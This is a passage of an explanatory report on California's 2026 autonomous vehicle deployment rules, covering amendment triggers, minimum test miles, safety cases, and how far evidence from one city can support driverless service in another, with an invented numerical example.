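California's 2026 regulations make the stages compulsory. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a minimum of 50,000 miles for cars in each testing phase. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules don't change.

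A company that already has a deployment permit needs an amended one before it makes any of seven changes listed in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in certain weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
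- different days or hours of operation

Most of these changes would also lead an analyst to add a selection node or check for overlap. The list omits new software releases, although Waymo traced its school bus violations to one. It also omits changes in remote staff, which the company only has to report within 10 business days.

For a car service, the amendment requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles. This is half the minimum for a first deployment application, so the state in effect gives the company partial credit for its earlier driving. The company must drive these miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", but the rule sets no minimum for the new area or for any one condition. A company that drove 5 per cent of the miles in rain, for example, could meet the requirement with only 1,250 rainy miles.

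At City B's forecast rates, 25,000 miles would produce about 25 hard-braking events, enough to detect a rise of about two-thirds. The chance of at least one crash would be about one in ten. So the minimum is long enough for a reasonable test of common events if the company makes a forecast first, which the rule doesn't require.

Miles driven outside California do not count towards the 25,000, because the company has to drive all 25,000 under a California testing permit. A heavy-truck company needs 250,000 test miles for an amendment, but it may drive up to 200,000 of them elsewhere if it submits the reports that California requires. It may also submit a summary of testing in an ODD that is "the same or comparable". The regulations don't define "comparable", so the company and the department have to decide which differences matter between, for example, a Texas freeway and a Californian one.

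The department approves an application if it is satisfied from the testing that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. According to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The department therefore has wide discretion, which it could use to ask a company why its record in Los Angeles should count in Sacramento.

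### Safety cases and the reuse of evidence

A company would naturally defend its use of evidence from another city in its safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by "a body of relevant evidence", that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. A company that cites its Phoenix miles implicitly claims that they are relevant. The required elements on the ODD and on testing cover matters such as how the company derives its test requirements and looks for unsafe scenarios that nobody has yet identified, but they do not include a justification for that claim.

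The department also decided that companies should describe how their evidence supports the safety case instead of submitting all of it, since the full evidence may be very long and highly technical. An assessor may therefore never see the data, which makes the argument more important. The department may consult outside experts, who could ask for both the argument and the data.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for evaluating autonomous products, is also built around a safety case. As Waymo described it in 2020, the standard calls for specific goals and evidence-based arguments that the ADS meets them, but does not prescribe an overall design process or safety method. A developer could include a selection diagram and a transport formula in such an argument. According to Covington, some companies objected that California's requirement was broader than UL 4600's definition of a safety case, and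 the department rejected the objection.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use ASAM OpenODD, a standard for describing an ODD that gives engineers a shared vocabulary computers can process. Two companies that use it can agree on what counts as heavy rain, but they still need evidence that an ADS handles heavy rain equally well in two cities. The UN rules adopted in June 2026, like California's, rely on a safety case and monitoring in service.

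None of the provisions described here requires a company to explain why results from one city should apply in another. California's truck rule comes closest, because a manufacturer that submits out-of-state testing must assert that the two ODDs are comparable. A regulator could extend this to cars by asking for a list of the mechanisms that might differ in the new area, a forecast of common events there, and the observed counts of those events. A company that already compares each city with a baseline should have most of this information.

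### How much local evidence is enough

Waymo presents entering a new city as something it has largely mastered. It calls its ADS a "generalizable Driver" and says local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city". The argument has some force because the same software drives in every city. A fix for a fault found in Miami also applies in Phoenix, and each new city adds situations that the next one may share.

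A count of the problems found in each city before launch could test Waymo's claim about local peculiarities, but the company has not published one. Even if 15 cities had all passed the same comparison, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of similar cities that would fail it would be 18 per cent. Like statistical pooling, that calculation treats the next city as a random draw from the same group.

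Safety researchers put more weight on evidence from the conditions in which the car will drive. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance warn that safety assurance completed at the design stage can "quickly become obsolete" as conditions change, so they propose that the car keep checking its safety after launch. Their parking system would combine current readings of light, fog and other conditions with test results to estimate how reliable its object detector is. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give partial weight to evidence from earlier conditions. Waymo also tied safety evidence to driving conditions in its 2020 paper, arguing that any measurement of safety "must address the particular ODD" (operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to drive).

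The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much local evidence a company needs, and the answer depends on how much harm a delay would do. In the invented example, human drivers in City B have 8.35 crashes per million miles and the forecast for the ADS is 4.3. A 200-car fleet would drive about 900,000 miles in a month. If the forecast is right and people would drive those miles instead, delaying the fleet by a month would lead to 3 or 4 additional crashes. If the true ADS rate is double the forecast, the delay would not add crashes, because the ADS would crash slightly more often than people do.

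On these numbers, 13,000 supervised miles are worth driving, since a small team can finish them in a month while the company prepares the service. Those five cars would need more than 16 years to drive the 3 million miles required to test the forecast against actual crashes. A company that accepts the shorter test must still rely on evidence from other cities about severe crashes, and on a small initial fleet to limit the harm if that evidence doesn't apply.
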